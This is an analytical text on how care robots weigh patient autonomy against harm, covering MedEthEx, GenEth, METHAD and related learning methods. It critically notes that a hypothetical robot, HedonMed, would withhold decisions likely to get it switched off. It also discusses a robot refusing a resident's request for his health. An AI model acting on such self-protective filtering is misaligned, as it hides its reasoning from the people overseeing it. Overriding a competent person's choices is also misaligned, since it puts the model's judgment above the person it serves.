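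Someone might object to the second premise by arguing that a machine should also have a duty to defer to people. The reply is that human judgement is too prone to prejudice to justify such a duty. The argument depends more on the first premise, which assumes that only consequences make actions right and that happiness is the only good. Ross denied both assumptions, so his followers have no reason to accept the premise.

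The proposal includes an imaginary robot, HedonMed, as a rival to EthEl, the Andersons' medication-reminder robot. HedonMed counts autonomy as part of welfare, because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives, and has no separate duty to respect it. On rare occasions it would therefore override a fully autonomous patient for her own good, which EthEl would not do.

HedonMed often won't have the time or information to work out everyone's welfare, so it falls back on rules of thumb. This idea comes from the British philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that people should follow familiar moral rules in everyday life and calculate consequences only when they can do so properly. HedonMed would keep calculating in the background and drop the rule's answer once it had a better one. At first it would behave much like EthEl, but their behavior would differ more as HedonMed learned.

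An obvious objection is that nobody can put a number on welfare. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* replies that patients do something similar when a doctor asks them to rate their pain from 1 to 10, and that a robot with several duties needs numbers too. Both points are fair, but rating pain is easier than saying how much pain an hour of independence is worth, and HedonMed constantly has to make that kind of comparison. A single duty removes the need for weights between duties, but the measure of welfare then needs its own weights, which a nurse or a relative would find harder to see.

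The religious patient is a problem for HedonMed as well. The antibiotic would probably save his life, so HedonMed has good reason to press him to take it unless treatment against his beliefs would make him very unhappy. Buchanan and Brock would accept his refusal. The case raises the question of how far a machine's decisions must agree with a patient's religious views, which a note to the argument sets aside.

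The standard for "good enough" is also hard to apply. An action meets it if it makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy. If a resident refuses to take her tablet, calling the nurse may upset her and leaving her alone may upset her daughter, so the standard, read strictly, rules out both options.

A more troubling problem is that HedonMed would have a decisive reason to withhold any decision it expected to seem so inhumane that everyone involved would agree to switch the robot off. This is meant to keep its decisions consistent with medical opinion. But a nurse reading its advice couldn't tell whether HedonMed had judged an option best for the patient or merely unlikely to get the robot switched off.

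### Calculating a weight

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, designers can sometimes calculate, instead of guess, a weight large enough to guarantee that the program's best plan is an ethical one. A reinforcement learning program learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. The multi-objective version gives separate rewards for separate goals, and the designer combines them with weights.

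Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each lunch tray it delivers, and entering rooms without waiting for an answer to its knock would let it deliver at most 3 more trays in a round. The designer subtracts an ethical point for every intrusion. If an ethical point is worth more than 3 delivery points, a single intrusion loses more points than the extra trays could add, so the best plan never includes one. A weight of 3.1 is enough, and the designer doesn't have to decide exactly how many trays privacy is worth.

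The guarantee depends on the designer's description of the building and on what counts as an intrusion. The conflict it settles is also easier than the one in the medication case, because nearly everyone agrees that privacy should come before serving lunch slightly sooner. When autonomy conflicts with preventing harm, there is no agreed ethical plan for the calculation to protect, so someone has to decide which choices are right before anyone can calculate a weight.

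There are also reasonable compromises that no set of weights would select. Suppose one plan for a resident's day scores 10 on autonomy and 0 on safety, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. The two extreme plans average 5 on each goal, so at least one of them always has a higher weighted total than the compromise. Her family might still prefer the compromise, because it doesn't sacrifice either goal completely. For the robot to choose it, the designer would have to add a minimum score for each goal, much as Pontier and Hoorn had to add a rule for full autonomy.

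### A fixed veto instead of a weight

Designers can also fix the duties and let one of them block an action. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) proposed a care-home robot of this type for a competition at a robotics conference. The idea comes from guide dogs, which learn to disobey unsafe commands.

In one example, Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression, misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot suspects that the bag contains cigarettes and offers him chewing gum, but he insists on the bag. The robot compares his request with its permanent objectives, which include his health, and finds a conflict. It refuses, gives a reason, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

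Pontier and Hoorn put autonomy first, whereas this robot puts health first. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that their design assumes Mohammed shares the goal of staying healthy, although he might choose to smoke if the decision were entirely his. They also say that the framework leaves designers to decide when a robot should disobey. In this example, the house rule against smoking makes the robot's refusal easier to defend. Without that rule, a competent adult's wish to smoke would look much more like the religious patient's refusal, and the veto would override it.

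The veto also does not settle conflicts between one health risk and another. Fetching the bag may aggravate Mohammed's breathing problems, and refusing may deepen his depression. Paster and colleagues have no weights for comparing the two, so much depends on how the robot words its refusal and what it offers him instead. The robot could also be wrong about the bag, which, as they point out, might just contain his phone.

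## Fixed duties with learned priorities

Designers who can't defend a weight of 0.52 may still be able to say which action was right in a particular case. A learned-priority design relies on these judgments instead of preset weights. MedEthEx, a 2006 program for cases where a patient refuses treatment, is a good example to follow step by step because Anderson and colleagues published its training cases, their scores and the principle it learned.

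### From four verdicts to a principle

MedEthEx scores each duty on a scale from −2 to 2. For non-maleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe, preventable harm, and 2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. Beneficence works the same way for the patient's quality of life. Autonomy takes only three values: −1 for trying again to change the patient's mind, 1 for accepting a refusal that the health worker considers less than fully autonomous, and 2 for accepting a fully autonomous one. Autonomy never scores −2 because nobody in this dilemma forces treatment on a patient.

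The program has to learn when one action "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. In Training Case 1, the religious patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life. Trying again to persuade him scores 2 on non-maleficence, 2 on beneficence and −1 on autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and 2. Accepting is the right answer, so the program subtracts the scores for trying again from those for accepting, which gives duty differences of −4, −4 and 3. This is a positive example because accepting supersedes trying again.

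Swapping the two actions also gives a negative example from the same case. If accepting is preferable to trying again, trying again can't be preferable to accepting, so "supersedes" must be false for differences of 4, 4 and −3.

Training Case 2 involves the man who believes false rumours about a medicine for his symptoms. Trying again scores 0, 1 and −1, and accepting scores 0, −1 and 1. The right answer is again to accept. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives differences of 0, −2 and 2, and the swapped version has 0, 2 and −2. The other two training cases involve the man who denies that he has cancer and the man with the growth on his face.

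| Training case | Right action | Δ non-maleficence | Δ beneficence | Δ autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. Relief of symptoms, false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy, denial of the cancer | try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Facial surgery, resignation | try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

MedEthEx learns from these examples by inductive logic programming, which builds logical rules that cover every positive example and no negative one. Each MedEthEx rule is a clause that sets a minimum for each of the three differences. The lowest possible difference is −4, so a minimum of −4 has no effect.

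A starting clause that sets every minimum to −4 covers all four positive examples, but it also covers the four swapped ones. The clause has to be made more specific by raising its minimums until it no longer covers the swapped examples.

One change, a minimum of 3 on autonomy, is enough for Training Case 1. It keeps the religious patient's case, which has an autonomy difference of 3, and excludes all the swapped examples, which have differences of −3, −2, 2 and 2.

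This clause does not cover Training Case 2, where the autonomy difference is only 2, so the program needs another clause. A minimum of −1 on autonomy excludes the swapped versions of Training Cases 1 and 2. A minimum of −1 on non-maleficence excludes the swapped chemotherapy case (−2, −2, 2), and a minimum of −3 on beneficence excludes the swapped surgery case (0, −4, 2). Training Case 2 meets all three minimums. The same procedure gives one clause for each of the remaining cases.

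| Clause | Minimum Δ non-maleficence | Minimum Δ beneficence | Minimum Δ autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | none | −2 |
| 4 | none | 3 | −2 |

An action needs to satisfy only one clause, as in the Nao robot's principle. The four clauses amount to the consensus rule that a refusal should be challenged only if it is less than fully autonomous and involves some harm or a severe loss of benefit. Pontier and Hoorn later turned this rule into weights.

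### How much the 18 cases prove

The dilemma has 18 possible cases because the harm and the benefit at stake can each be absent, moderate or severe, and the refusal can be fully autonomous or not. From four training cases, the program learned a principle that covers all 18, and Anderson and colleagues take this as support for their approach. They think the principle also supports Ross's view that non-maleficence is a stronger duty than beneficence.

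The test is less demanding than it sounds, though, because 12 of the other 14 cases follow from the training cases by common sense. If it is right to accept a fully autonomous refusal when the patient's life is at stake, it is right to accept one when less is at stake, which covers eight cases. If a partly autonomous refusal should stand when there is little to gain from treatment, it should stand when there is nothing to gain. And if some harm and some loss of benefit together justify trying again, so do the three combinations in which one or both are worse. Only the remaining two cases require the program to go further. In both, a partly autonomous refusal risks harm but gives up no benefit.

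The program also needed four clauses for four training cases, so it didn't find a pattern several of them shared. It generalised by making each clause as permissive as the negative examples allowed. Anderson and colleagues admit that this can be "somewhat speculative", because a clause may cover cases nobody has judged. They defend it as a form of reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's method of going back and forth between principles and judgments about cases until they are consistent. On this view, a principle is open to revision whenever a new case shows that it goes too far.

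The verdicts came from Buchanan and Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views Anderson and colleagues describe as reflecting a general consensus. They don't report having an independent panel judge the 14 remaining cases. The result shows that the method can recover a simple rule from a few well-chosen examples, but not how well that rule would fit the judgments of ethicists outside the project.

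### Why thresholds fit where a sum fails

Anderson and colleagues chose logical rules because they didn't want to assume too much about how duties relate to one another. It isn't clear, for example, whether every duty can be ranked against every other, or whether a duty that outranks a second duty also outranks everything the second one outranks. Some groups of duties may also behave differently from others. Using linear weights means assuming the answers in advance, because any duty can then compensate for any other at a fixed rate, so Anderson and colleagues thought weights weren't expressive enough.

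Their own training cases confirm this. The cases include the religious patient and the chemotherapy patient, and no set of weights on this scale gives the right answer for both either.

The clauses do give the right answer for both, because a clause can ignore a duty. Clause 1 sets no limit on harm or benefit, so once the autonomy difference reaches 3, the amount of harm the refusal involves doesn't matter. At an autonomy difference of 2, clause 1 doesn't apply and harm counts.

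Each case can be pictured as a point in a three-dimensional space, with one axis for each duty difference. A weighted sum divides this space with a flat plane, while each clause marks out a box, and several boxes together can form a staircase of any shape. Some set of clauses will therefore fit any verdicts, as long as the verdicts depend only on the duty differences and doing better on a duty never counts against an action. A perfect fit to the training cases thus proves very little, since the program can always give each case its own box.

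The staircase can also go wrong in situations that the training cases don't cover. In the refusal dilemma, harm and benefit never conflict, because both favour trying again. Suppose instead that a resident lets the robot choose between resting her sore ankle, which prevents some harm, and an outing that would do her a great deal of good. If autonomy is equal, resting might lead by 2 on non-maleficence and trail by 4 on beneficence. Resting then supersedes the outing under clause 3, but the outing also supersedes resting under clause 4.

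None of the 18 cases contains this conflict, so it doesn't count against MedEthEx as an adviser on refusals, but it matters for a robot, which has to make many other kinds of choice. Anderson and colleagues planned to find out whether the principle worked in other dilemmas with the same three duties. They also point out that a computer can check a principle in this logical form for consistency. Checking every possible combination of differences would have found the problem, but fixing it would still require a verdict on a case in which harm and benefit conflict.

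### Learning numerical influences from ethicists' ratings

A program can also learn numbers instead of thresholds. In 2022 Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published *METHAD*, a program that advises on a much wider range of medical dilemmas. Their examples include parents who want to stop their ten-year-old's chemotherapy because of its side effects, although it is working well, and a patient with limited capacity who requests a treatment that would probably make her life worse without prolonging it.

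METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of nodes joined by weighted connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the case, such as whether the patient has the capacity to decide, and others for the principles of beneficence, non-maleficence and autonomy. The network has 21 nodes and 54 connections, and it works as follows:

- each node adds up the values of the nodes that influence it, after multiplying each value by the weight of its connection;
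- an S-shaped curve converts the total into a number between 0 and 1;
- the node passes this number on to the nodes that it influences;
- the program repeats these steps until the values settle.

An output node then gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour of it). A result of 0.5 or more counts as approval.

People decided what the nodes stand for, and a genetic algorithm set the weights. It starts with random sets of weights and keeps those that produce recommendations closest to the ethicists' answers. It then combines these into a new generation, adds occasional random changes, and repeats until the results are good enough or stop improving.

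The data consisted of 69 cases, mostly from published casebooks. Where a book gave no clear answer, the team's ethicists supplied the decision that they thought a hospital ethics committee would most likely reach. In each round of testing, the program trained on two thirds of the cases and faced the remaining third as new ones. Meier and colleagues report these results:

| | Training cases | Test cases |
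|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the ethicists' answer | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Agreement on whether to treat | 92% | 75% |

The rows measure slightly different things. If the ethicists' answer is 0.6 and METHAD gives 0.45, the program's answer is close but counts as wrong. If the ethicists give 1 and METHAD gives 0.55, its answer counts as right although it is much further away.

Some drop from training to test was likely, because each training set had only about 46 cases for 54 connections. METHAD's makers call it a feasibility study and say they would need hundreds more cases to make it robust. Still, one disagreement with the ethicists in every four new cases would be too many for a robot that acts without asking anyone.

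METHAD had difficulty with competent patients who refused very beneficial treatment. At first its output was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer, which meant that it too strongly favoured treating people against their will. Many of its training cases paired a large gain in life expectancy with a decision to treat, and it didn't easily learn that a competent refusal can override such a gain. The team improved the results by adding variations of the cases in which autonomy was decisive. MedEthEx needed only the religious patient's case to learn that a competent refusal can override benefit, because a threshold clause can disregard benefit altogether.

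Learned weights don't have to be simply added up. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) proposes learning the weights of moral reasons along with factors that strengthen, weaken or cancel them. In its example, you promised your mother to eat a piece of cake, which gives you a reason to eat it, but that reason loses all its weight if she releases you from the promise. Full autonomy could cancel the reasons for challenging a refusal in the same way, much like multiplying the harm and benefit scores by 0.

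Alcaraz and colleagues tested their method on artificial cases with randomly generated structures and hidden weights. After training on 200 cases with up to 50 considerations, the program gave the right answer in roughly 90% to 95% of 300 new cases, depending on the formula for combining weights. Without training, and with every consideration weighted equally, it was still right in 62% to 73% of them. Much of the accuracy came from information about which considerations supported or cancelled others, which the program was given. In a care home, people would have to supply that information.

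### Learning a ranking from corrections

A robot could also learn priorities the way many people do, by being told when it has done something wrong and why. In *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) models machine ethics on the common law, in which earlier decisions bind later courts and the law grows as judges decide new cases. She discusses a robot childminder as a possible application. Different people can add norms at different times, so nobody has to write them all in advance. She developed the approach with the philosopher John Horty, whose logic of reasons underlies the systems that followed.

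In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into an algorithm for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent has a set of rules, each linking a fact to an obligation, and some rules rank above others. When rules conflict, a higher-ranked rule overrides a lower one. The program blocks every action that doesn't fit the remaining obligations, and the agent pursues its ordinary goal with the actions that are left.

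In one example, an agent delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It should rescue a drowning person, but it should wait if somebody is on the bridge, because crossing would push that person into the water. When somebody is drowning while another person blocks the way, an agent that hasn't ranked the two rules picks one at random. If it waits, a judge tells it that it should have attempted the rescue because a person was drowning. The agent adds the rescue rule if it doesn't already have it, ranks it above the rule it acted on, and chooses the rescue next time.

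The agent starts with no rules, so this approach goes slightly beyond learning how to rank given duties. But designers still have to supply the facts it can recognise and the types of action that can be obligatory.

A ranking of this kind can express what MedEthEx learned. Suppose a robot treats a fully or partly autonomous refusal as a reason to accept a patient's decision, and harm, severe loss of benefit or mild loss of benefit as a reason to try again. If it ranked a fully autonomous refusal above harm and severe loss of benefit, both of these above a partly autonomous refusal, and a partly autonomous refusal above mild loss of benefit, it would give the right answer in all four training cases without any numbers. After wrongly accepting the chemotherapy patient's decision, it could learn from a single correction that harm outranks a partly autonomous refusal.

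This robot, though, learns only when it acts wrongly and someone notices, whereas MedEthEx did all its learning before anyone used it. If the robot happens to choose correctly between two unranked reasons, the judge has nothing to correct, so the reasons stay unranked and the robot chooses at random again the next time. Rehearsing in a simulation would avoid the danger to residents, but only for conflicts that the designers think to include.

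A ranking also makes it hard for small reasons to add up. A resident who skips a vitamin tablet, leaves her lunch and drinks very little may need a nurse by evening, even if none of these alone would justify a call. Alcaraz and colleagues criticize Horty's approach because a ranking has no natural way to combine the weights of several reasons. Designers could add "has skipped several things today" as a separate fact, but they would have to anticipate every combination that matters.

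Later work has developed the approach but has not yet tested it in care. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes agents that recognise morally relevant facts, use a learned set of reasons to infer obligations from them, and act within those obligations. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, place such a reasoning system around an AI agent of almost any design. One module works out which types of action are permissible, the agent chooses the most effective action within those limits, and a guard enforces those limits. Their example is a therapy chatbot that must sometimes choose between confidentiality and preventing self-harm. Proof-of-concept versions exist for a trial-and-error learner and a language model, but Jahn and colleagues leave a full empirical evaluation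 to future work.

### When verdicts conflict

All of these methods need verdicts, and people will sometimes give conflicting ones. Suppose a second ethicist thinks that the health worker should press the religious patient to take the antibiotic. Her verdict makes differences of 4, 4 and −3 a positive example for MedEthEx, but the original verdict made them a negative one, so no rule can fit both. Someone has to drop one of the verdicts, or find a morally relevant difference between the two ethicists' cases and add it to the scores. Anderson and colleagues accept this limit and train the program only on cases where ethicists agree. The program therefore has the least guidance on the most disputed cases, but people discover the conflict before it gives anyone advice.

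If a new verdict conflicts with MedEthEx's principle but not with any earlier verdict, the program can revise the principle, but the revision may have side effects. Under the current principle, the program challenges a partly autonomous refusal that involves moderate harm and no loss of benefit, which is one of the two cases that went beyond common sense. If ethicists decided that this refusal should stand, the program would have to tighten clause 3 and add a clause to cover the new case. The least restrictive clause that works requires a difference of at least −1 on both beneficence and autonomy and sets no limit on harm. The program would therefore accept such refusals even when the harm was severe, until someone gave it a case that ruled this out. Anyone who adds a verdict should recheck the program's answers to all 18 cases, which is easy here but would be much harder with seven duties.

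METHAD would still give a recommendation when ethicists contradict each other. If one ethicist rates a treatment 0 and another rates the same treatment 1, no set of weights can match both, but the genetic algorithm still returns the weights with the smallest overall error it has found. The recommendation may fall between the two ratings or close to one of them. A user who sees 0.5 can't tell whether the case is finely balanced or two ethicists were certain of opposite answers. Retraining on a new verdict can also shift any of the weights, and so change recommendations in unrelated cases.

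This tolerance is useful when the errors are random. Alcaraz and colleagues replaced the verdicts in up to 40% of their training cases with random ones, and accuracy on new cases stayed above 90%. They conclude that the method could handle noisy, inconsistent real-life data, whereas inductive logic programming requires people to remove inconsistencies first. But moral disagreement usually doesn't cancel out the way random mistakes tend to. If a third of the nurses in a home consistently put safety before autonomy and the rest do the opposite, a program that averages their verdicts will mostly learn the majority's view and treat the minority's as noise, and no learning method can settle whose judgments should count.

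Conflicting corrections are most dangerous for a robot that learns a ranking. Suppose one judge has taught the delivery agent to put the rescue first, and another later tells it that it should have waited. The algorithm of Baum and colleagues only adds rankings, so each rule would rank above the other. The rules would defeat each other, and neither obligation would remain. The agent could then do nothing for either person, which neither judge wanted. Baum and colleagues recognise that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future research. For their first implementation, they planned an automatic judge with hand-written rules that guarantee consistent feedback. This avoids the contradiction, but somebody must first write down the ranking that the agent is supposed to learn.

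Jahn and colleagues give one "Moral Advisor" the final say. If the latest correction replaced the earlier one instead, the robot's priorities would depend on who worked the last shift. The advisor can be a user, an overseer, a committee of experts, a set of agreed norms or a mixture of these. The members of a committee would have to settle their disagreements before correcting the robot.

Even a single, consistent adviser can teach the robot the wrong lesson, because the two may not observe the same things. Suppose a nurse sees a resident shake her head at the tablets and tells the robot that it should have stopped because the resident had refused. If the robot's camera missed the gesture, its priorities may have been fine. The correction would nevertheless teach it to rank refusals above whatever reason it had acted on, and it would be no better at noticing such gestures.

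## Letting the system find the duties

MedEthEx could learn how to trade off three duties because people had already specified the number of duties and how finely to grade each one. GenEth, a later program by two of the same researchers, starts without that information. *GENETH*, a 2013 paper by Anderson and Anderson, describes how the program builds a principle in a dialogue with an ethicist. The paper's main example is a medication-reminding robot that must choose whether to notify an overseer when a patient won't take a tablet.

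GenEth starts with no duties, no scales, and a principle under which every action is preferable to every other. The ethicist enters the dilemma and its two actions, then describes one case at a time.

### Four cases and four duties

In the first case, the patient will come to harm if she doesn't take the tablet on time. The ethicist says that the robot should notify the overseer, because not notifying involves harm. Since harm is present in the wrong action, GenEth proposes a duty to minimise it, and the ethicist confirms this. The program gives the duty the smallest possible scale, from −1 to 1, and scores notifying 1 and not notifying −1. The duty difference, Δharm, is therefore 2. (Δharm compares scores on the duty to minimise harm, so a positive number means less harm.)

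Like MedEthEx, GenEth swaps the two actions to get a negative example, here with a Δharm of −2, and raises the minimum until the principle excludes it:

Δharm ≥ −1

GenEth then prompts for a case with the opposite answer. The ethicist describes a tablet that would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but she doesn't want it now. The robot should not notify anyone. The right action lacks the relevant feature, benefit, so the program proposes a duty to minimise it. The ethicist rejects this, and GenEth changes it to a duty to maximise benefit.

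Now the right action has nothing in its favour. Notifying scores 1 on benefit, not notifying scores −1, and no other duty applies. GenEth requires the preferable action to do better on at least one duty. A wider scale for benefit wouldn't help, because notifying would still be ahead, so the program prompts for a feature that is present in not notifying. The ethicist supplies respect for the patient's autonomy. She also adds it to the first case, where notifying went against the patient's wishes too. The principle becomes:

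Δharm ≥ 1, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

Benefit is now one of the duties, but neither clause mentions it. GenEth therefore prompts for a case in which the right action provides more benefit. In the ethicist's third case, the tablet would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the robot should notify the overseer although the patient doesn't want it. On the existing scale, this case has exactly the same scores as the second one but the opposite verdict. The ethicist removes the contradiction by widening the benefit scale to run from −2 to 2. Δbenefit is now 4 for the powerful tablet and still 2 for the mild one, and GenEth produces a new principle:

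Δharm ≥ 1, or Δbenefit ≥ 3, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1)

MedEthEx had these three duties from the start, and Anderson and Anderson treat their recovery as a first validation of GenEth. But MedEthEx also had a clause that protected fully autonomous refusals, while this principle uses a narrower autonomy scale that doesn't separate them from other refusals. The robot would notify the overseer about a religious patient's refusal of a life-saving drug just as it would about a frightened patient's. Notifying the overseer is easier to defend than pressing the religious patient to take the drug, because it only brings in a person who can talk to him.

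The fourth case goes beyond MedEthEx. The tablet offers a small benefit, but the patient doesn't respond to the reminder one way or the other. The robot should notify the overseer, which contradicts the verdict on the second case. This time the ethicist says that interaction is missing, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. The final principle is:

Δharm ≥ 1, or Δinteraction ≥ 1, or Δbenefit ≥ 3, or (Δharm ≥ −1 and Δbenefit ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δinteraction ≥ −1)

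For the silent patient, notifying leads by 2 on interaction, which satisfies the second clause.

### Why a contradiction is useful

The third and fourth cases changed the principle because each contradicted an earlier case. As with MedEthEx, no principle can give opposite verdicts on cases with the same duty differences, so if both verdicts are right, the scores must be missing something. Either one case has a feature that the other lacks, as with the silent patient, or both have a feature to different degrees and the scale is too coarse to show it, as with the two tablets.

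This reasoning assumes that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other relevant respect, which few philosophers would deny. This assumption also makes the method useful when ethicists disagree. Anderson and Anderson (2014) point out in *GenEth* that the program can show whether they disagree about which features are present, to what degree, or how much those features matter.

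But GenEth can find contradictions only between cases that somebody has entered. In the final principle, the harm scale still runs from −1 to 1 because nobody has described a case of mild harm. Suppose a resident refuses a tablet and will get a slight headache without it. Notifying the nurse has a 2-point advantage on harm, the same as it would for an essential heart drug, so the robot notifies the nurse. An ethicist who thought this excessive could enter the case with the opposite verdict. The new case would contradict the first, and GenEth would prompt for a wider scale.

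### What the machine works out for itself

Descriptions of GenEth can make it sound more independent than it is. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as analysing a situation to determine its ethical features. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent*, call it a method for discovering the relevant features, though they add that it does so through a dialogue with an ethicist. In the medication example, the ethicist names all four features. The program's share of the work is smaller:

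| | The ethicist | GenEth |
|---|---|---|
| Features | names them and says which action involves them | prompts for a new one when the scores can't explain a verdict |
| Duties | confirms or rejects each proposal | proposes to maximise or minimise each feature |
| Scales | decides when to widen them and enters the new scores | sets the first range, from −1 to 1 |
| Priorities | gives a verdict on each case | works out the clauses and their minimums |

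GenEth uses a simple rule to turn a feature into a duty. It proposes to maximise a feature that is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and to minimise it in the opposite situation. The rule gave the wrong duty the first time it was applied to benefit, and the ethicist had to correct it using common sense. GenEth really learns only the clauses from the cases, and MedEthEx could already learn those.

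Still, the prompts are valuable. An ethicist who describes a mild tablet may not mention autonomy because it seems too obvious. GenEth makes her state it, because the verdict doesn't follow from the scores without it. A designer who writes down a list of duties gets no such prompt.

She can't tell from the prompts which missing feature is the right one. Suppose she had said that a patient who hasn't answered has made no decision for the robot to respect. Both actions would score 0 on autonomy in the fourth case, and the contradiction with the second case would disappear. GenEth could then find a principle with only three duties that fits all four cases. The four cases don't favour either description of the silent patient, but the resulting principles would differ in other cases. If a resident ignores the offer of a vitamin tablet she doesn't need, a robot with a duty to maximise interaction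 notifies the nurse, while a robot without that duty has no reason to.

Anderson and Anderson give the system no duties at the start, to minimise bias and because different domains may need different duties. Later researchers who combined logic with learning from cases have preferred to start with some rules. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) describes a system that judges the conduct of agents dealing with customers. Its designers first encode the ethical codes that give clear instructions, and the system uses inductive logic programming only when it has no rule for a case. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) also lets designers write the rules, have the system learn them from annotated cases, or combine the two. A care home usually has written policies on refused medication, so it would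 make sense to begin with those and use cases to fill the gaps.

### Preferring each action to the other

GenEth's principle fits all its training cases. Anderson and Anderson call the principle's answers to other cases provisional, but they make the stronger claim that the preference relation it defines is transitive, meaning that if one action is preferable to a second, and the second to a third, the first is preferable to the third. They say this is why a robot can use the principle to sort a list of actions.

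The three-duty principle isn't transitive. A calculation with invented scores, which doesn't come from the Andersons, shows this. Suppose a robot can press a resident to do painful exercises (X), let her rest as she wishes (Y), or cancel her exercises without asking her (Z).

| Action | Minimise harm | Maximise benefit | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Y | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | −2 | −1 |

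Subtracting Y's scores from X's gives differences of −2, 3 and −2. The 3 on benefit satisfies the clause Δbenefit ≥ 3, so X is preferable to Y. Subtracting X's scores from Y's gives 2, −3 and 2. The 2 on harm satisfies the clause Δharm ≥ 1, so Y is also preferable to X.

Z is also preferable to X, because it leads by 1 on harm. If the relation were transitive, Z would be preferable to Y, since X is preferable to Y. But Z is worse than Y on every duty, and the differences of −1, −1 and −2 satisfy no clause.

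The example applies the principle to three unrelated actions, but GenEth learned it for a dilemma with only two, notifying and not notifying, whose scores were always mirror images of each other. A reader could fairly object to extending it this way. However, Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, print the same three clauses and propose that a robot use the discovered principle to choose among all its ethically significant actions.

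As with MedEthEx's principle, two clauses can also conflict when there are only two actions. In the 2014 paper, GenEth learned a principle for when a car should take control from its driver. One clause favours any action that leads by at least 1 on staying in lane, and another favours any action that leads by at least 1 on preventing imminent harm. Suppose the driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back towards him. The first clause favours taking control, and the second favours leaving the driver alone, which is clearly right. GenEth would add the missing limit to the first clause if someone entered this case, but it was not among the six training cases.

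In the later eldercare robot, Liao and colleagues handle such conflicts with a rule that if each of two actions is preferable to the other, neither counts as preferable. This removes the contradiction between X and Y, but X is now tied with both Y and Z, while Y still beats Z. Anderson and Anderson say the principle divides actions into ordered groups of equally preferable actions, but these three can't be grouped that way.

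### How the eldercare robot's principle copes

The Nao robot's ten-clause principle was meant for ranking several actions, and it does better. After a refusal, with a fully charged battery, only one order fits the clauses. In the same case with a low battery, the principle prefers charging to seeking a task, but also seeking a task to charging. Charging scores 3 higher on readiness and 2 lower on good, which is just enough to satisfy one clause, while seeking a task satisfies another. The contradiction doesn't affect the robot's choice here, because warning the patient ranks above both.

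If the refused tablet were trivial, every harm score in the low-battery table would be 0, and charging and seeking a task would tie for first place. A robot running out of power would then have no ethical reason to prefer its charger to its waiting position. Designers could easily add a tie-breaker, but only if they noticed the tie.

Liao and colleagues' rule for ties can't repair every failure, because some sets of scores produce a circle with no ties in it. Take three actions that score 0 on every duty except readiness and good:

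| Action | Maintain readiness | Maximise good |
|---|---|---|
| P | −2 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 0 |
| R | 2 | −1 |

P beats Q, Q beats R, and R beats P. The first two results follow from a clause under which a gain of 1 on good justifies a loss of up to 3 on readiness, since the loss is 2 each time. That clause doesn't let P beat R, because P is 4 behind on readiness. R beats P under another clause, where a lead of at least 3 on readiness can outweigh a shortfall of 2 on good.

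These scores are also invented, and neither of the situations that Liao and colleagues print contains such a circle. But a sorting routine works reliably only if there are no circles. Given P, Q and R, it would still return a list, and the action at the top could depend on the order in which the program compared them. A nurse who asked why the robot had chosen P would be told truthfully that P is preferable to Q, but might never learn that R is preferable to P.

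### Asking ethicists whether they agree

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with an Ethical Turing Test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine is intelligent by comparing its answers with a person's. In the Andersons' version, ethicists and the program respond to the same dilemmas, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicists'. They reported the results in 2014, and a journal version of the GenEth paper appeared in *Paladyn* in 2018.

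The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminding, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists each answered every question, and 123 of their 140 answers, or about 88%, matched the program's. All five agreed with the program on 17 questions, and most of them did on the other 11.

One of the five was the project's ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without her, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%, and the individual rates range from 75% to 89%. That is still well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two actions.

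About 60% of the questions came from the training cases. A principle that fits its training cases has to give the expected answers to these, so they test only whether other ethicists agree with the verdicts that GenEth learned from. This is useful to check because the method depends on consensus. But only about 11 new questions, fewer than three per domain on average, test how well the four principles generalise.

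The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to leave such sensitive decisions to a machine. They have a point, but a care robot that responds to refusals faces similar decisions every day.

The researchers also expect agreement to rise if they reword the questions to bring out the ethical features more clearly. It probably would, but an ethicist who reads that a patient "will be harmed" and "refuses" has little scoring left to do, and real refusals don't come with those descriptions. The test checks the step from scored features to a verdict but leaves out the harder step of scoring the features of a real case.

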